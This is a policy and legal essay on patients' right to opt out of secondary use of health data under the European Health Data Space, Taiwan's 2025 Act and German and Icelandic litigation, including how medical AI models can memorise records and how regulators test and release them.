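Suppose a disease registry replaced patients' names with codes years ago and did not keep the key. Marta opts out, and the national register records her opt-out under her insurance number, but the disease registry cannot tell which record is hers. DG SANTE concludes that the right to opt out does not apply at this point, so the registry sends the authority all its records. The authority may have information the registry lacks, and it must remove Marta's record if it can identify it. Otherwise, her record goes into the secure processing environment with everyone else's.

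A registry that cannot match its records to names does not have to identify patients who have opted out. This is sensible, because finding those few people would require the registry to hold everyone's identity again, which would make all its patients easier to expose. But a neighbour may still recognise a record that the registry cannot match to a name. DG SANTE gives the example of a patient with a certain rare disease, in a certain age group and municipality, whom the registry need not identify. People with rare diseases could therefore be the easiest to recognise and among the least able to withdraw. The ban on re-identification still protects them, but it only restricts what users do with the data. It does not remove the records of patients who asked not to be included.

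Misek and colleagues go too far in assuring readers that no "backdoor" use of opted-out people's data is possible. They interpret the provision as simply confirming that the opt-out does not cover anonymous data, but the provision does not mention anonymous data. According to the guideline itself, the opt-out covers pseudonymised data only when the responsible body can identify the person by reasonable means.

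How well the opt-out works therefore depends largely on when a country applies it. A hospital that still has its patients' names can remove the right records before it replaces the names with codes. The guideline appears to favour this order, since it treats pseudonymising or anonymising data for secondary use as processing that the opt-out already forbids. The opt-out is harder to apply to databases that removed their patients' identities long ago.

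### The dispute over refusal

The Commission's original 2022 proposal contained no right to opt out of secondary use. During the negotiations, the drug industry warned that such a right would damage science, while patient and civil-rights groups wanted either consent or a stronger right to refuse.

The industry argues that if people who refuse to share their data differ in age, illness or background from those who stay, studies may reach the wrong conclusions about them and models may predict badly for them. Rare diseases are the greatest worry, because a study may have few patients even before anyone refuses. Separate national systems add to the problem for anyone who needs data from several countries. Misek and colleagues repeat all these concerns, which suggests that many officials share them.

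The case for requiring consent is that patients spoke to their doctors in confidence, and that an opt-out protects only those who hear about it. The guideline partly accepts this by treating an opt-out as a safeguard within a system authorised by law, not as presumed consent. That is more candid than counting silence as agreement, but it means the scheme needs a justification that does not rely on patients having agreed.

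In December 2023 the European Parliament voted to require explicit permission for the use of genetic and some other sensitive data, with an opt-out for the rest. The final regulation instead provides an opt-out for all data. It lets member states add stricter measures, apparently including a consent requirement, for genetic and other molecular data, biobanks and wellness apps. For all other data, recital 52 prevents member states from keeping or introducing a consent requirement for requests made under the regulation.

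Industry gained automatic inclusion of patients' records, an end to most national consent rules, and protection against withdrawals from projects already under way. It did not get complete datasets, because only public authorities can use the exception that gives access to opted-out records. Patient and civil-rights groups won a right to opt out without giving a reason, which companies cannot override, and countries may set stricter rules for the most sensitive data. The groups did not win a consent requirement, and opting out may have no effect on records that nobody can match to a name.

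The Commission must report by March 2033 on how people use the opt-out and how it affects public health, research and fundamental rights, which could reopen the argument. Meanwhile, debate over the details continues. The consultation on the draft guideline in November 2025 drew 85 responses, mainly from public bodies, research organisations and private organisations. Few or none came from 11 EU countries, including Italy and Poland. The drafting group classed 58 percent of the comments as out of scope or not applicable.

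### A company applies to train a diagnostic model

Suppose the company from Marta's story now wants to build a model that diagnoses heart failure from X-rays and blood tests. It is based in her country and wants records from 12 hospitals there. On 3 September 2029 it submits a complete application.

| Step | Who is responsible | Latest date without extensions | Latest date with extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
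| **Decision on the permit** | Health data access body | 3 December 2029 | 3 March 2030 |
| **Supply of the records** | The 12 hospitals | 3 March 2030 | 3 September 2030 |
| **Access for the engineers** | Health data access body | 3 May 2030 | 3 November 2030 |

The company may therefore wait eight months, or 14 if the authority uses both extensions, and the authority can take longer still to prepare the data. In the first step, the authority checks whether the company needs pseudonymised data and whether it needs all 12 hospitals. An ethics committee takes part if national law requires one. The authority estimates the fee before it issues the permit, and the company can still withdraw at that point.

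The hospitals can ask for more time, claim protection for trade secrets or complain to the authority, but they have no veto.

Marta's deadline for opting out is the day the authority issues the permit. If that is 3 December and the register recorded her opt-out on 2 December, the hospitals or the authority must exclude her records. If she opts out on 4 December, the company can still use them, even if no hospital has sent them yet. The application was on the authority's website in the preceding weeks, but she would have had to know to look for it.

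If the company wants to add new patients a year later, it must apply again because, according to DG SANTE, only public bodies can get a permit that includes regular updates. This time, Marta's opt-out counts. If the company also wants genetic data, it must wait until March 2031 and meet any stricter rules the country has made.

When training ends, the authority has to decide whether the model's parameters contain personal data before it lets the company take them away.

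## What changes when the data train a model

A researcher who compares two heart drugs leaves the secure processing environment with counts, averages and margins of error. An official can check these and blank out any count small enough to point to one person. A trained model leaves as a file of numbers. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi et al., 2026) tested one that forecasts the next event in a patient's hospital record. The model has 49.5 million parameters, about 217 for each of the 228,508 patients whose records it learned from, and nobody can tell by reading the parameters whose records they reflect.

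| | Ordinary statistical study | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| **Traces of individuals** | Counts and averages, which an official can check | Parameters from which someone may recover part of a record |
| **Copying and reuse** | Others can cite the result | Others can run the model or train it further |
| **Later uses** | Mostly follow from the question the study asked | May include tasks nobody had in mind at the start |
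| **Withdrawing one person** | Rerun the analysis, often in minutes | Train again, which can take days or longer |

These are differences of degree. An official can check a risk score with ten parameters as easily as a table, and an insurer can misuse a published statistic just as it can misuse a model.

### How a model memorises a patient

Memorisation means that a model's parameters retain something about a particular training record beyond the patterns it shares with other records. This can happen because training adjusts the parameters only to reduce the penalty on the training records. In Marta's case, the computer can reduce the penalty by fitting the parameters to a common pattern, such as breathlessness followed by heart failure. It can also fit them to an oddity in her history, which improves the prediction only for her. Memorisation tends to increase with more parameters, fewer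 patients and more passes over the same data.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, use tuberculosis to illustrate the difference between generalization and memorization. A good model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with a cough and weight loss, but not for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's training record contained the diagnosis.

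Models memorise repeated text more, and medical notes are repetitive because doctors copy text from one visit to the next. Deleting exact duplicates does not solve the problem, as *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. People with chronic illnesses, whose doctors update the same note for years, are therefore probably more exposed than people who rarely see a doctor.

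### Two kinds of test

One test for memorisation gives the model part of a patient's record and compares its output with the rest. A model that has learned medicine well will often guess right, so testers repeat the exercise with similar patients whose records were not in the training data and count only the difference as memorisation. Tonekaboni and colleagues also change a personal detail, such as the patient's age, and leave the rest of the record alone. If a small change makes a sensitive prediction disappear, the model may have stored that person's record rather than learned a general pattern.

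The other test, called membership inference, asks whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Suppose a model gives Marta's actual hospital admission a probability of 0.60, but gives the admissions of similar patients outside the training set only 0.30. The penalties are −ln 0.60, or 0.51, and −ln 0.30, or 1.20, and the gap suggests that her record was in the training set. An attacker can learn how large a gap indicates membership by training imitation models on known sets of records. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes this method and warns that small hospital datasets are especially vulnerable to it. An attacker can also pool evidence, as in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026), which combines the scores of many short segments of one person's heart recordings because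 a single segment provides too little evidence.

How much an attacker gains by learning that someone was in the training set depends on who else was in it. Membership alone reveals something private if the set contained only patients from an addiction clinic (*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, 2026), but almost nothing if it contained everyone in the country with health insurance. A mandate that covers a whole population therefore weakens this attack, but it may also cover disease registries, where the attack would matter.

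### What tests on health records have found

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) found serious privacy leakage. The researchers further trained a general language model on 378,035 doctors' notes about 26,948 patients of small American family practices. The notes included names, and the researchers chose patients who had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, such as HIV, depression or abortion. They then asked the model to write a note about a patient, giving it only what a particular kind of snooper might know.

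When a snooper knew just public facts, such as age, sex and occupation, on average only 4.8 percent of the generated note matched the patient's records word for word. Copying increased most when the snooper had the details on an appointment reminder (the patient's name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice). With these, 95.9 percent of the generated notes contained at least one copied passage of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and those notes drew on about three different visits on average.

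The researchers also measured how well the output separated patients with a diagnosis from those without it, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the appointment details, the model scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. For matched patients outside the training set, the scores were 0.29 and 0.32 lower, or about 0.62 and 0.50. Most of the model's ability to identify these diagnoses therefore came from training on the person's own notes. The scores cover only notes that mentioned the condition, which was about a third of them for these two diagnoses.

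Some of this overstates the danger of a mandate. Boilerplate made up 36 percent of the copied text, and under a European permit the company would receive records with codes in place of names, so typing in Marta's name should reveal much less. But software that strips names from free text misses some. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a diagnostic model on 10,000 American inpatient records that still contained identifying details. The model reproduced 3,192 of these details, mostly dates and ages but also 901 names. When the researchers read 200 outputs themselves, they found 30 identifying details the detection software had missed, and 98 other sensitive facts, such as a history of alcohol abuse, that it was not designed to find.

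Engineers also cannot avoid memorisation by stopping training once a model performs well. In a second model that Li and colleagues tracked during training, copying had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass over the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

Stibbe and colleagues got a more reassuring result from a model trained on coded records of diagnoses, drugs and test results, without notes. Being in the training data made no detectable difference to how often the model produced a depression diagnosis for patients who had one. Given a short stretch of a record that matched only one patient, it did so in 16.4 percent of attempts for those in the training set and 16.8 percent for those outside it.

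The researchers also planted a canary, an artificial marker used to detect memorisation. Before training a second copy of the model, they attached a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's record. Medical knowledge cannot predict a random label, so a model that recovers it must have memorised it. On the 0.5-to-1 scale, the model scored 0.549 for training patients and stayed at chance for others. As a control, they trained a model far too long on only 1,000 patients, and it recovered the labels almost perfectly. The test can therefore detect strong memorisation, but it found very little in the full-sized model.

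The two studies differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most. Ronaghi and colleagues used free text, names and a larger model, while Stibbe and colleagues used codes and more patients. But the comparison suggests that a model trained on a national claims database is much safer than one trained on doctors' notes. The European Health Data Space covers both kinds of data. On this evidence, supporters of mandates could argue, though they seldom do, that a large compulsory dataset may expose each patient less than a small voluntary one.

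### When European regulators treat a model as anonymous

The company can take its model out of the secure processing environment only if the model counts as anonymous. The main guidance on this is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. The EDPB brings together the EU's national data protection authorities.

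The board found that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal that data, so a model is not always anonymous just because it contains only numbers. It is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract training subjects' personal data from the parameters or obtain it by querying the model, even by accident. Regulators decide case by case, using evidence the company must supply. They must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost and time of an attack, other information the attacker might have, and how the company releases the model.

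The model that Ronaghi and colleagues built would plainly fail, since anyone with an appointment reminder could use it. Stibbe and colleagues' model is a harder case, because the board requires the likelihood to be insignificant "for any data subject", but their main result is an average over all patients. A model could pass on average and still expose the few people with the most unusual histories. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore test patients with rare diagnoses and patients over 85 separately, and a regulator who applied the board's wording strictly would have to do the same.

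The board also considered a company that trains a model on data it processed unlawfully and then makes the model anonymous. In that case data protection law no longer applies to the model, and the earlier breach should not affect its later use. Suppose a hospital forgets to remove Marta's records even though she opted out in time. She could complain about the hospital, and the regulator could punish the breach, but on this reasoning the company could keep selling the anonymous model.

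### Opting out before, during and after training

Taiwan's *National Health Insurance Data Management Act* (Ministry of Health and Welfare, 2025) does not apply opt-outs retroactively, and the European opt-out is not retroactive either. How much opting out achieves therefore depends on when the patient does it.

| When the patient opts out | European Health Data Space | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the project gets permission** | Her records stay out, if the holder or authority can identify them | Her records stay out once the insurer has marked them, which may take 30 days |
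| **During training** | Her records stay in the dataset until the permit ends | The authorities may not supply her records again, but what they have already supplied is unaffected |
| **After release of the model** | The model does not change, and later permits exclude her | The model does not change, and later projects do not receive her records |

In Europe, the cut-off for opting out is the date of the permit. Taiwan instead bans supplying marked records to outside users, so a patient who opts out after approval but before delivery seems to keep her records out. The Act is less clear about researchers already working with her data at one of the government's secure sites, because the authorities could be said either to have supplied the data already or to supply it each day.

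Misek and colleagues, like DG SANTE, defend the European rule as a way to keep analyses checkable. That is a good reason to keep Marta's records available for checking a finished model, but a weaker one for letting the company train a new version on them four years after she opted out, which the rule also seems to allow while the permit lasts. A law could treat checking a model and training a new one differently, but neither of these laws does.

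An opt-out can also become less effective when a company builds a new model from an old one. Suppose Marta opts out after the company releases its first model, and the company later obtains a new permit to improve it. The new dataset excludes her, but if the engineers start from the old parameters, the new model begins with whatever the old one retained about her. Further training does not reliably erase it. Li and colleagues compared an open medical model before and after additional training, and found that 62 to 87 percent of the memorised passages from one collection of clinical guidelines appeared in both versions, depending on the length of the prompt. The results may differ for patient records, but this finding gives no reason to expect that new training removes old data.

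Taiwan requires holders to destroy insurance data they obtained before the Act takes effect, unless they are government bodies performing their legal duties. This duty reaches back further than any opt-out, but it applies to the data, and the Act does not mention models that researchers had already trained on them.

### Removing a patient from a trained model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from particular records. The only sure method is to delete the records and train again from the beginning. Stibbe and colleagues' fairly small model had a training budget of four days, so if even one patient withdrew per day, its developers could not retrain for each withdrawal and would have to collect requests and retrain occasionally.

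Engineers can reduce the computation needed for retraining by dividing the patients into, say, 20 groups from the start, training a separate model on each, and averaging the predictions. When Marta withdraws, they retrain only her group's model, which takes a twentieth of the computation. The saving shrinks quickly as more patients withdraw, since 20 random withdrawals would affect about 13 of the 20 groups on average. Each model is also trained on fewer patients, which is a serious drawback for rare diseases.

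Adjusting the finished model takes less computing. Training moved the parameters to reduce the penalty on Marta's record, so engineers can move them the other way until the model predicts her history no better than that of a patient whose record was not in the training data. Going too far worsens predictions for patients who resemble her, while stopping too early leaves traces of her record that later training may bring back. Near-duplicate sentences about Marta may also survive in her husband's notes or in a letter filed under another patient. Testers can show that the known attacks no longer work, but this does not prove that the information is gone. Once other companies have copies of the parameters, nobody can ensure that they all install the corrected version.

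Engineers can instead limit in advance what the model learns from any one person, using a method called differential privacy. In its simplest form, it guarantees that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and for any set S of possible trained models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S).

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, including Marta's records can make any outcome at most about 10.5 percent more likely. An attacker learns very little from the model about whether she took part, and removing her records afterwards would hardly change the model. Engineers achieve this guarantee by adding random noise during training, which makes the model less accurate, starting with rare conditions.

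### What an opt-out means for a general model

Even if a model could perfectly unlearn a person's records, it would still be unclear what people agree to when they leave their records in. An authority can publish the question behind a study of two heart drugs, and a patient can understand it, but a model that forecasts any event in a medical history, such as England's Foresight, has no single question. The same model might later help a hospital plan its beds, a drug company choose patients for a trial, or an insurer estimate costs.

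Biobank volunteers have long agreed to research that nobody had yet designed, but someone still decides on each new project and can refuse it. If a company takes away an anonymous model, the authority may never decide about that model again, so a patient who accepts the first use in effect accepts the later ones too. It is uncertain whether the European ban on using the data to set insurance premiums applies to a model that contains no personal data. Taiwan's Act more explicitly bars applicants from using their results for any purpose outside the approved project, but the text of that rule does not mention anyone who later receives the model.

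Opting out of training also protects people less than they may expect. In Stibbe and colleagues' test, the model produced a depression diagnosis about as often for depressed patients it had never trained on as for those it had. It inferred what it could from patterns in other people's records. Opting out keeps a patient's history out of a model, but only rules on how organisations use models can stop a doctor or insurer from running the patient's data through it to make predictions.

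The industry's worry that refusals skew the data is also a legal one. Peluso Lopes (2026), in *Secondary Use of Health Data for Training Generative AI Models*, notes that the EU's AI Act calls for representative training data and that opt-outs may make such data harder to obtain, particularly if they are all-or-nothing and the public lacks awareness and trust.

### Checking models before they leave

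Defenders of mandated access reply that secure environments and checks on exported models deal with most of these worries. The company never holds Marta's records, and the authority can refuse to release a model that leaks patient data. The authority can also test a model better than any outsider, because it has the training data and can compare patients whose records were used with patients whose records were not. Tonekaboni and colleagues have published their testing code, as have Ronaghi and colleagues. A hospital that sells records under a private contract may have no comparable check.

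This is a strong answer to the fear of exposure, at least for coded data, if authorities plan for it. Canaries work only if someone plants them before training, and a fair comparison needs patients whose data the engineers kept out of training. An authority would have to require both in the permit. It would also need staff who can attack a model, and testing would add months to a process that can already take more than a year.

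Passing a test shows only that a model withstood the attacks that the testers tried. Stibbe and colleagues limit their finding in this way, and the EDPB expects regulators to take technological developments into account. Because revoking a permit does not bring back parameters that the company has already published, the authority has to judge now whether a model will withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet.

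One way to reduce this risk is to keep the model inside the secure environment and let hospitals send it queries. The authority could log the queries, block suspicious ones, approve each new use and replace the model after a round of withdrawals. This would restore much of the control lost when a model is released, including some control over what it is used for. But a public authority would have to run a medical product day and night, and a company could not easily build a business on a model it may not remove from the environment.

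## What courts have required of compulsory insurance databases

People in an insurance database usually did not agree to join it, unlike members of a research cohort. The law obliges them to hold insurance, their doctors must report diagnoses and treatments to be paid, and the insurer keeps the bills. By 2014 Taiwan's single public insurer covered more than 99.9 percent of the population, according to the Taipei Times (2022). In Germany, civil servants, the self-employed and higher earners can insure privately and so stay out of the statutory insurers' database, but almost nine in ten people are in it.

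The main dispute is over insurers passing these records on, since hardly anyone disputes that they need them to pay bills. A state that compels people to give up information for one purpose needs a reason to use it for another, and it may owe them something because they had no choice. Taiwan's Constitutional Court has given the most detailed ruling on this. A German lawsuit over the same question is undecided, and Iceland's Supreme Court ruled on a similar one in 2003, long before there was demand for such records for AI.

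### Seven letters in Taiwan

In May and June 2012, seven people in Taiwan sent registered letters to the National Health Insurance Administration, the public insurer, refusing to let it release their records for anything other than running the insurance. Three campaign groups co-ordinated the letters, according to the Taiwan Association for Human Rights' *Constitutional Court Rules on National Health Insurance Case* (2022).

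Outside researchers could at the time get the records from two databases. A national research institute had run one since 2000, and the health ministry opened the other in 2011, adding other records such as births, deaths and disabilities. The insurer turned the seven down within weeks, saying that research on the records improved health care and that its controls were strict enough.

The seven sued and lost. The Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back for a second hearing in 2014, but they lost again, and their last appeal failed in 2017. That December they petitioned the Constitutional Court, seeking a way to opt out of the database themselves. They did not contest the insurer's own use of the records, and they told the court that they did not want to destroy the database's completeness.

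### What the Constitutional Court decided

The Constitutional Court (2022) gave its judgment, number 111-Hsien-Pan-13, on 12 August 2022. Its fifteen justices split differently on each question.

| Question | Answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| **May public bodies and academic institutions use the records for health research without consent?** | Yes | 10–5 |
| **Does the law provide independent supervision of personal data?** | No, which risks being unconstitutional | 9–6 |
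| **Does a statute set clear rules for storing the records and passing them on?** | No, which is unconstitutional | 15–0 |
| **Can people have their records left out?** | No, which is unconstitutional | 12–3 |

On the first question the court applied its strictest test. In 2005 it had used a milder one to strike down a law that required everyone's fingerprints for identity cards. The justices reasoned that health records deserve more protection than fingerprints because they can show where a person lives and works, whether a partner has beaten them, and which illnesses run in the family. Under the strict test, the state must pursue an especially important public interest by the least harmful means that serves it, and the public gain must be in proportion to the private loss.

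The majority found that health research met this test. Taiwan's constitution obliges the state to promote health, and research produces knowledge that anyone can use. The data protection law allowed public or academic bodies to use the data only for health purposes and only after direct identifiers were removed. Fully anonymous data would do less harm, but the court did not consider them a substitute, because researchers could not use them to compare variables for the same person.

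The court found that pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, reduced the intrusion enough to make compulsory research use acceptable. Patients kept their rights, however, because someone could in principle still trace the records to them, and the court held that such records remain personal data however difficult the tracing is. In *Constitutional Court Found National Health Insurance Database Lacking Proper Privacy Protection*, Juang and Niu, two lawyers at a Taipei firm, warn clients that data they have encrypted or anonymised may therefore still fall under the data protection law.

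The court based the right to opt out on the same reasoning. It said a person's control over their data includes both consent beforehand and the power to stop the use afterwards, and that a law can override the need for consent without removing the power to stop the use. The health ministry had objected that withdrawals would bias research samples, but the court did not resolve that argument. It faulted the law because it barred every opt-out without any weighing of the person's privacy against the purpose of the research, and it allowed the legislature to write exceptions to the right.

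The justices agreed unanimously that a statute must specify who may receive the records, for what purposes and under whose supervision. The insurer and the ministry had run their databases under guidelines they wrote themselves. Justice Tsai Tzung-jen, writing for three justices, added that the data protection clause only lifted a ban on researchers receiving health data. On this reading, whoever supplies the data needs separate legal authority.

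The court gave the authorities three years to fix these problems. If they had not passed a law on withdrawal by then, anyone could demand that the insurer stop. Justice Hwang Jau-yuan (2022), in a partial dissent that four colleagues joined, called this fallback the sharpest teeth in the judgment.

### The dissenters' case for going further

Hwang agreed that researchers should have access to insurance records, but he thought the majority had announced a strict test and then applied a lax one. The insurer deleted only names and addresses, and it replaced other identifiers, such as identity card numbers, with codes. American health privacy rules list 18 kinds of detail to remove before data count as de-identified. The insurer also offered researchers a choice of two files, a sample of two million people or the entire population, whether or not a project needed so many. The majority had treated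 all health research as especially important, although some of it is done for a master's thesis or commissioned by a company.

Compulsory insurance was central to his argument for the opt-out. He reasoned that people can avoid the insurer collecting their data only by never using their insurance, so in practice as well as in law they have no chance to consent beforehand, and withdrawing afterwards is their last defence. He conceded that the claimants had not pointed to any case of widespread harm from the research databases, but argued that the absence of a disaster does not justify removing people's only means of protecting themselves.

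The authorities had said that an opt-out would cost too much to run. Hwang replied that, under the strict test, administrative cost cannot justify overriding a constitutional right, and that the authorities had offered no figures. Taiwan's biobank law already let participants withdraw. In June 2022 the government had offered an opt-out to blood donors whose stored samples it wanted to test for coronavirus antibodies.

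His answer on bias is weaker. He pointed out that the two-million-person file is already incomplete, and that only about 5.4 percent of people had opted out in England. But a random sample makes results less precise without biasing them, whereas people who withdraw may differ from those who stay. The low opt-out rate does limit the error. Suppose 10 percent of a population has some illness, 5.4 percent of people withdraw, and those who withdraw are twice as likely as average to have it. Researchers would measure a rate of about 9.4 percent. That error would rarely mislead a health ministry, though it could be much larger for a stigmatised or rare disease whose patients leave in greater numbers.

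The Taiwan Association for Human Rights also welcomed the opt-out but regretted the rest of the ruling. It warned that officials and powerful companies would treat the ruling on the data protection law as permission for other large data collections, since that law still had no procedure for deciding what counts as the public interest. The concern is reasonable, because the opt-out the court required covers only data the insurer passes on, while the clause it upheld applies to health data from any source.

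### The Act of 2025

The legislature missed the court's deadline. The cabinet approved a bill in May 2025, and legislators proposed six more. By 9 June the committee had discussed 13 articles, agreed on three and postponed the other ten, according to the health ministry's report to the legislature (2025). The fallback therefore took effect on 12 August 2025, and the insurer began accepting opt-outs, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The Act was passed on 2 December and promulgated on 19 December, according to Tseng, Juang and Pan in *Promulgation of the National Health Insurance Data Management Act*. It came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the broadcaster ETTV America (2026).

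A person can opt out at any time, for all their data or only some kinds, by applying at one of the insurer's offices or through its app. According to the insurer's notice to applicants, a request made in the first half of a month takes effect on the 20th, and one made in the second half takes effect on the 5th of the next month.

For the first 30 days after the Act came into force, the ministry and the insurer had to stop accepting new research applications. Anyone who did not opt out in that time is "deemed to have consented", although they can still withdraw later. The government presents the pause as time for people to learn about the change and choose, but the Act requires only public disclosure of the right to opt out, not a letter to each insured person. Someone who heard nothing in August 2026 has now legally consented. The European guideline by Misek and colleagues does not count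 silence as consent. The practical result for a silent patient is the same, but the Taiwanese wording lets officials claim consent that most people may never have given.

Nobody may apply to use the data for commercial profit. Only public bodies, medical and academic institutions, universities in Taiwan, and organisations that a government agency commissions may apply. If Marta lived in Taiwan, the company that wanted to predict heart failure from her bills could not apply on its own behalf. A hospital could train such a model for research, and a company might be able to do so under a government commission.

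The Act nevertheless requires an applicant that derives "industrial benefits" from its results within 15 years of applying to pay a share into the National Health Insurance Fund, which pays for everyone's care. The Ministry of Health and Welfare sets the share by regulation. The payment partly meets Carter and colleagues' condition that research should not exploit the people whose data it uses, and the European regulation has no equivalent. It is less clear how the payment fits with the ban on commercial purposes. The most natural reading is that a research project may later lead to a product if profit was not its purpose, but officials reviewing applications will have to rely largely on what applicants say their purpose is.

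The ministry must set up a council to advise on policy and handle disputes about applications and opt-outs. At least three-quarters of its members must come from outside government, including experts, representatives of human rights and patient groups, and members of the public with no stake in the matter. Because the ministry appoints every member and also runs one of the databases, the council is hard to describe as the independent supervision that the court found missing. But the court left the legislature free to choose between one general authority and separate bodies for each field, and Taiwan has been preparing a general data protection commission since 2023, so the council need not provide that supervision alone.

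An opt-out does not stop the insurer from supplying records to courts, prosecutors or supervisory authorities, or to government agencies that need them for their legal duties. Agencies may also obtain records to prevent imminent danger to someone's life, body or property, in which case they must publish the purpose and the period of use. Research applications go to a committee that includes civic groups and members of the public, but agencies' requests for their legal duties do not, even though these are the requests that can cover people who have opted out. The court had asked the legislature to weigh privacy against purpose, but the legislature did little of this when it wrote a general exception for "statutory duties".

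The government defends the Act mainly by arguing that it replaces in-house guidelines with law, as the court required. It also argues that an ageing population, more chronic illness and the strain on health budgets make research on the records more valuable. In its leaflet on the database, the insurer credits it with more than 9,000 published papers. When the cabinet approved the bill, Premier Cho Jung-tai also said that the government had to keep up with AI and big data as well as protect privacy (Taipei Times, 2025).

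The Act does not mention AI. It requires only that results contain nothing from which someone could identify a person. The insurer's question-and-answer sheet (2025) is stricter, allowing researchers to take out only aggregated data or the results of statistical analysis. A model file with several million parameters is not obviously either. If the insurer follows its own description, a hospital could train a model at the designated site and be unable to take it out.

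### Germany's database and the right to object

Germany's law began with fewer gaps than Taiwan's because parliament itself created the database and set its purposes. The Digital Healthcare Act of 2019 requires the statutory insurers to pass on billing data, including diagnoses, operations and prescriptions, and they have done so since October 2022. The data go first to a collection point and then to the Health Research Data Centre, part of the federal agency that licenses medicines. Parliament first limited storage to 30 years, but according to heise online the limit is now 100, so records from a person's childhood could still be stored after their death.

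In a 1983 case about the compulsory census, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to informational self-determination, meaning a person's right to decide in principle who uses their data and for what. In March 2020 the court declined to suspend the 2019 law's rules on passing on billing data, without deciding whether the law was valid. It accepted that the intrusion could be serious, but found that this did not clearly outweigh the harm of blocking a law that might turn out to be valid.

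Two insured people, both supported by the campaigning group GFF, then went to the social courts, which hear disputes about public insurance. Constanze Kurz, a computer scientist and spokeswoman for the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, sued in Berlin because she feared a leak. The other claimant sued in Frankfurt because he has a rare disease and worries that an employer could recognise him in the data. GFF's *Database with health data of 73 million statutorily insured individuals* reports that both won interim relief against the collection, the Frankfurt claimant only on appeal. Interim relief protects the person who asks for it until the main case ends, and it shows little about whether the database is lawful for everyone else.

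Kurz's main case stopped in February 2023 because the data centre could not operate or show a finished security plan. GFF resumed the case after the centre began giving researchers access, and in February 2026 her lawyer, Matthias Bäcker, submitted a new brief. By then parliament had changed the law. Since 2024 any person or company may apply for access if the purpose is on the permitted list, which now includes developing AI systems for health care.

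The GFF brief argues that this makes an already risky database harder to justify. It has three main complaints.

The first concerns central storage. The insurers already hold the data, so a central copy gives attackers a second target. Bäcker wants the insurers to keep the records and compute results jointly, using cryptographic methods that reveal none of the records to the other parties. He concedes that this may not suit every project. Training a large model this way would take far more computing power than using one central copy, so the method suits statistics better than model training, the use that worries him most.

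The second complaint is about how the data centre checks applications. Even for pseudonymised records of individuals, the rules require it to check only whether an application is plausible. It may ask a working group for an opinion, but need not follow it. Bäcker wants an independent, expert body with a veto, at least for AI and commercial product development. He argues that AI training needs especially large sets of individual records and that outsiders may later reconstruct parts of them from the model. The tests on coded hospital records described earlier suggest that this danger is small for a large, well-trained model, and the German database consists of coded billing data. But his point about the application check does not depend on the size of the danger, because checking only whether an application is plausible will not show whether a model leaks records.

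The third complaint is the lack of a general right to object. The data centre has itself argued in court that the ordinary European right to object, which requires a personal reason, applies to its database. A person with a rare disease may therefore be able to object when a healthy person cannot. Bäcker says that everyone should be able to refuse without giving a reason, and cites England, Finland, the European Health Data Space and the Taiwanese judgment. He would accept a graded right, stronger against AI and drug development than against basic research. The present system cannot offer a graded right, because the data centre has no way to communicate with the people in its database.

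The data centre has submitted an opinion from medical researchers who consider re-identification unrealistic and warn that objections would distort the data, above all for rare diseases. Bäcker, who also fears thieves, answers that the opinion considers only authorised users. He adds that a blackmailer does not need to be certain of an identity. He cites a researcher who in 1997 found the governor of Massachusetts in supposedly anonymous medical data by matching his date of birth, sex and postcode. That example applies only partly, because the German insurers remove the day and month of birth. Nobody has yet carried out such an attack on this database, so both sides' experts are making predictions.

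A social court cannot strike down a federal statute. If the judges think the law breaches the German constitution, they must refer it to the Federal Constitutional Court. If they find that it conflicts with European law, they must not apply it in Kurz's case. Either outcome would take time, and parliament may act first. In July 2026 the government put forward a bill (GeDIG) that deals with objection. A general right to object would remove only the third of the three complaints. From March 2029, Germany will in any case have to honour opt-outs when someone requests the data under the European regulation.

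### Iceland: a daughter's objection

Iceland's parliament passed a law in December 1998 that allowed the government to license one company to build a national database of health records. The licence went to deCODE genetics, which planned to study the records alongside genetic and family data. The law did not require hospitals and doctors to supply records. As in Taiwan, however, patients had given the information to get treatment, and it would go into the database unless they opted out.

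Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir asked the authorities to keep her dead father's records out of the database. They refused, because the law let people opt out only for themselves. She lost in the district court, but in November 2003 the Supreme Court ruled in her favour. It held that she had an interest of her own, because her father's records could reveal hereditary traits that she might share, though she could not act on his behalf.

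The court then held that the law fell short of the privacy protection that Iceland's constitution requires. The law required names and identity numbers to be encrypted before the records reached the company, but the records could still contain a person's age, place of residence, marital status, education and occupation along with their illnesses. In a country of under 300,000 people, such a combination often fits only one person. Under the law, nobody was to be identifiable, but the law left the licence and supervisory bodies to determine which details could go into the database and how the licensee had to prevent identification. The court held that supervision could not make up for the lack of rules in the law itself. deCODE never built the database, although the ruling was only one of its difficulties.

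### Conditions the rulings share

The Taiwanese and Icelandic judgments are binding only in their own countries, and the German demands are still one party's arguments. But the three cases concern many of the same issues.

| Condition | Taiwan, 2022 | Iceland, 2003 | Germany, undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A statute must settle the main rules** | Required | Required | The claimant says that gaps remain |
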